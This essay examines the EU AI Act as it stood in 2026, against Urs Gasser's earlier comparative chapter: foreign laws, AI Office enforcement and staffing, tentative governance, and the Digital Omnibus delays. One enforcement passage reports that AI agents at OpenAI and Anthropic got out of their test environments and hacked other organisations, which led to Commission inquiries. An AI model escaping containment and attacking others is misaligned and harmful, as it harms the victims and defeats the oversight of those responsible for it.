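### What happened to the laws Gasser compared

In his chapter, Gasser saw a trend towards risk-based rules in several countries, though he noted that the rules worked in substantially different ways. His examples outside the EU included the Canadian and Brazilian bills and President Biden's 2023 executive order.

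The Canadian bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024, and the lower house was still considering it during 2025. The Brazilian bill is the best evidence of copying among the three, since Gasser writes that the EU's Act inspired the way it sorts risks and that its plan for a new supervisory authority followed the EU's strategy. Mok records that President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Trump's replacement order aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and his action plan that July made winning the competition with China the top priority.

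The trend was therefore much more fragile than it looked in March 2024, when Gasser finished the manuscript. But these reversals do not prove that he was right about legal transplants. The American order was revoked after a change of president, and it had never been a copy of the Act. Canada's bill ran out of parliamentary time before anyone could see how it would work.

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, attaches duties to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, a category very like the Act's high-risk one. It has no list of banned practices, and its fines are much smaller than the EU's. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 with no penalties. Governments seem to be adopting the parts of the European model that suit them, roughly as one would expect from Gasser's view of path dependence.

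Mok thinks the Brussels effect is weaker for AI than it was for privacy and online services. Many governments now want their own language models and national champions. The United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls, areas where the EU is less united. Complaints from France and Germany that the Act overburdens start-ups have probably made it less appealing abroad.

Some signs point the other way. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, more of them in the United States than in any other country. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention. But many of them sell in Europe and have to comply there anyway, and a mention in a disclosure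 doesn't show how a company treats customers elsewhere. According to the article, some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by changing only their European services.

The *de facto* half of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast remains largely untested. They expected the *de facto* effect to be strongest for high-risk systems, and the duties for those systems do not apply yet.

Virkkunen has suggested that copying the Act may not matter much. Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that she said the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws. She has an obvious interest in presenting European rules as a global trend. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which the Act's high-risk duties are supposed to prevent. Still, if American applicants do end up as well protected as European ones, that would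 be good evidence for Gasser's belief that countries can pursue similar aims under very different laws.

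## Enforcing the Act and revising it

In his 2024 chapter, Gasser writes that the Act leaves enforcement mainly to the member states, and that the Commission chairs a European AI Board to coordinate them. He compares the structure to EU data protection law, under which national authorities investigate companies and can fine them heavily.

This still broadly describes the rules for high-risk systems, but the final Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for foundation models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission also does not chair the Board. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Ireland chaired the November 2026 meeting and that the Board will elect its future chairs for two-year terms.

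Amendments adopted in July 2026 moved more supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. If a company trains a model and also sells a chatbot built on it, the AI Office now generally supervises both, but a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a customer builds on the same model. The AI Office also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

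Critics have long complained that Ireland's data protection authority, which oversees many large American technology companies, was slow to act against them. The AI Act avoids that bottleneck by having model providers supervised from Brussels, but enforcement then relies heavily on one office.

Governments may not enforce strict rules, as the Chinese example showed. Gasser therefore advises lawmakers, while they write the rules, to train the civil servants and company managers who will have to turn abstract duties into daily work.

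### Enforcement in December 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish them for breaches during the first year. According to the European Commission, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding technical talks with them about how they assess and reduce risks.

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million. Fines for breaking one of the Act's bans can reach 7% of turnover or 35 million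 euros.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since turned to a more serious matter, the AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since.

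On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have little power over dangers that arise before a company releases a model.

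Some critics want the Commission to move faster. Uuk reports that the German MEP Axel Voss has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. The Commission had held its powers for only four months by December, so the absence of fines proves little. The small staff is more worrying. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030. An open letter that Pour Demain and others sent to EU leaders points out a related weakness, which is that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able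 to check such claims, such as how much computation a company used in training.

National enforcement is further behind. Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, including a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems on sale and serves as the country's point of contact. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no designated supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Commission can start legal proceedings against governments that miss the deadline.

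Countries that have acted have chosen very different enforcement structures. Cyprus gave all the main roles to one commissioner, while Finland spread the work among several bodies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar who has mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021, concludes in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (2026) that uneven enforcement now tests the single market more than differences between national rules do. The damage is limited for now because the high-risk duties do not apply. But the bans and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot already apply, and national authorities are responsible for most of that enforcement.

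### Acting before the effects are known

*Tentative governance* means making rules that leave room for experiment and that lawmakers expect to revise or withdraw. Gasser takes the term from the innovation scholars Stefan Kuhlmann, Peter Stegmaier and Kornelia Konrad. In his chapter he mentions it only in the notes, as one way to build benchmarks, evaluation and experiment into AI rules. He and Mayer-Schönberger argue for the approach more fully in their February 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, although they do not use the term there.

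Besides the uncertainty about which rules work, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger stress in their essay that nobody knows how AI will change the way people make decisions in the long run. Some libertarians in Silicon Valley conclude that governments should wait. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger answer that waiting is also a decision because it shapes society's direction, and they compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up.

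The two professors argue that lawmakers should act on what they know, gather evidence throughout the life of a law, and amend it when they know more. They call the apparent choice between acting badly and acting too late a fallacy because it assumes that lawmakers get only one attempt, when people make regulations and can change them.

The authors admit that this is hard because governments tend to keep the rules they have. They want regulators to "learn how to learn", which means improving both the rules and the methods used to collect and judge evidence. But the essay does not say who should collect the evidence, who should pay for it, or what finding would be enough to change a rule.

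The example of exploding boilers on early steam trains shows why a first attempt at regulation may target the wrong thing. But it makes correction look easier than it will be for AI. Everyone nearby knows when a boiler explodes, but an applicant rejected by biased software usually doesn't know why, and a regulator will see the pattern only if it collects data on rejection rates. Regulators therefore learn whether the rules work partly by enforcing them, and an office too small to check companies' claims will struggle to do so.

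The professors credit the emphasis on humility and learning to a "recent book" that they do not name, almost certainly *Guardrails*. *Guardrails* uses the term for the norms, laws and institutions that surround individual decisions, and says good ones help people decide well without deciding for them. Gasser ends his chapter with the same idea and lists qualities that guardrails should have, including diversity, self-constraint and plasticity (the capacity to change shape).

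The Commission's announcement in autumn 2025 that it would revise the Act prompted the essay. The Trump administration had apparently pressed for looser rules, while civil society groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now wanted to keep what they had won. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger write that they were uneasy because each side was convinced it was right.

That is a fair comment on tone, but the two sides were not making equivalent demands. The Act's defenders wanted to keep rules that had mostly not been applied yet. Anyone who wants to learn from evidence has a reason to let those rules operate long enough to see their effects.

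### The Act's own means of revision

The essay does not discuss how the Act itself provides for change, though Gasser's chapter covers sandboxes and standards. The law has several mechanisms:

- **Regulatory sandboxes.** A company and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system before it goes on sale. The authority points out legal problems along the way and writes a final report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies. A company that follows the plan in good faith escapes fines under the Act but still has to pay for any damage it causes. Authorities report each year on what they have learned.
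- **Delegated acts.** Parliament and the Council have lent the Commission the power to change certain details, such as the list of high-risk uses and the computation threshold for foundation models. Either of them can block a change, normally within three months.
- **Scheduled reviews.** The Commission has to consider every year whether the bans and the high-risk list need changing. The 2024 text also requires a full evaluation of the Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.
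- **Standards.** The European standards bodies can update the methods and tests behind requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without any change to the law.
- **Codes of practice.** Model providers, independent experts and others draft these with the AI Office. Signing is voluntary. A provider can use the code to show how it meets its duties, but it does not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with official standards. The AI Office can encourage updates as technology and standards develop.

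Most of these mechanisms change the Act's means but not its aims, which fits Gasser's argument reasonably well, since regulators are surer of the aims. But the full evaluation is years away, and no one can learn from standards that arrive too late. The EU made its first large revision through an ordinary amending law rather than through these mechanisms.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

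The main deadlines changed as follows:

| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Date adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
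| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

Lawmakers also weakened the duty to make staff competent in using AI. Companies must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Lawmakers moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. Providers who decide that their system is not high-risk, although it is in a listed field, must still register it, but with less information. The Commission had proposed going further by dropping this registration and replacing companies' literacy duty with encouragement from governments.

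The new dates also have a lasting effect. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally stays exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, and further copies of the same model share the exemption. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027, for example, can still sell it in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided it hasn't significantly changed the design. The delay gives companies 16 more months to launch exempt products. Software changes often, so many products will eventually lose the exemption, but the rule gives companies a reason to put off improvements.

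### Evidence or pressure

In the amending regulation, the European Union attributes the delay to standards arriving late and national authorities being set up late, which together made compliance costlier than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital omnibus for AI approved* likewise says the delay is meant to have standards and guidelines ready before companies must comply.

These reasons are sound. Most countries were missing from the list of contact points in March 2026. Without standards, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and risk a large fine for guessing wrong. The EU was therefore responding to evidence about its own preparations. It had learned nothing about whether the high-risk duties protect anyone, because no company had yet had to obey them. The governments that were late in naming authorities also sat in the Council, which approved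 a delay partly on the ground that authorities were missing.

The EU was also under pressure. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger mention American lobbying, and the *New York Times* found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. But evidence can support the same course as pressure does, and a missing standard is a problem whether or not lobbyists raise it.

Other changes came closer to learning in Gasser's sense. The ban on "nudification" apps addresses a harm that became widespread after lawmakers had finished the Act, and the regulation links it to the duty to keep the bans under review. The literacy duty had applied since February 2025, so companies had experience of it. But the reasons given for weakening it rest on reports from "stakeholders" and data on compliance costs. They include no findings on whether trained staff made fewer mistakes, and a regulator that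 measures only a rule's costs will nearly always conclude that the rule is too strict.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger offer only a partial test of whether lawmakers who change a rule have learned something or have simply given in. They defend changing the rules "once we have gained a better sense of what is needed", which implies asking what lawmakers knew in 2026 that they had not known in 2024. The delay passes that test as a response to late preparation, but late preparation would not justify permanently weaker duties. However, the essay expressly sets politics aside, and anyone who wants a rule changed can claim to have learned something. Gasser's chapter is more useful here because it recommends writing performance benchmarks into the law. If the Act had stated in advance which standards and authorities had to be ready, and what would happen if they were not, outsiders could have checked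 the delay against those terms.

The Commission's proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and other support, so the duties could have started earlier if these were ready sooner. Lawmakers replaced this condition with fixed dates. That made planning easier, but the duties will not start until December 2027 even if the standards are finished a year earlier.

The incidents of summer 2026 will be a harder test of whether lawmakers can revise the Act in response to evidence, since they had voted on the Omnibus before OpenAI disclosed the first incident. If they can change the Act within eight months because of new evidence of compliance costs, they ought to be able to change it because of new evidence of danger. Some MEPs have already proposed adding rules on liability for harm caused by AI.

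### The case for leaving the law alone

Lawyers have long objected to tentative governance because people need to know the law in order to plan. Suppose two companies sell similar hiring tools. One spends 2 million euros to be ready for August 2026, and the other spends nothing because it expects a delay. The delay came less than a week before the deadline, so the second company lost nothing by waiting. If lawmakers revise rules often, the careful company will learn to wait next time, and the law will lose some of its force before it applies.

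The best reply is that a fixed law can be uncertain too. Under the original date, companies would have had to meet duties before anyone had settled what they meant in practice, and EU institutions defended the delay partly on grounds of legal certainty. Lawmakers can also make change predictable by fixing when reviews happen, what evidence counts and how much notice companies get. This answers the objection to revision in general, but it does not excuse how the EU handled the Omnibus, when companies had to prepare for one deadline while lawmakers negotiated another.

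Civil society groups, which lobbied hard for the Act, object for a different reason. They fear that reopening it under American pressure would expose every protection in it to renegotiation. A large technology company can pay for lobbyists at every review, while a small charity may manage one campaign in a decade. Gasser's chapter supports this worry, since it describes extensive lobbying by large technology companies and the unequal resources of those who shape AI rules. His essay with Mayer-Schönberger treats such struggles as a normal part of politics and gives them too little attention.

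The strongest answer to the concern that revision could weaken the Act is that lawmakers can also use revision to strengthen it. They used the Omnibus to ban nudification apps, and they kept the registration requirement that the Commission wanted to drop. Still, most of the Omnibus changes reduced companies' duties. Regular revision would be safer for the people the Act protects if the AI Office and national authorities gathered their own evidence of harm instead of relying so heavily on what companies tell them.
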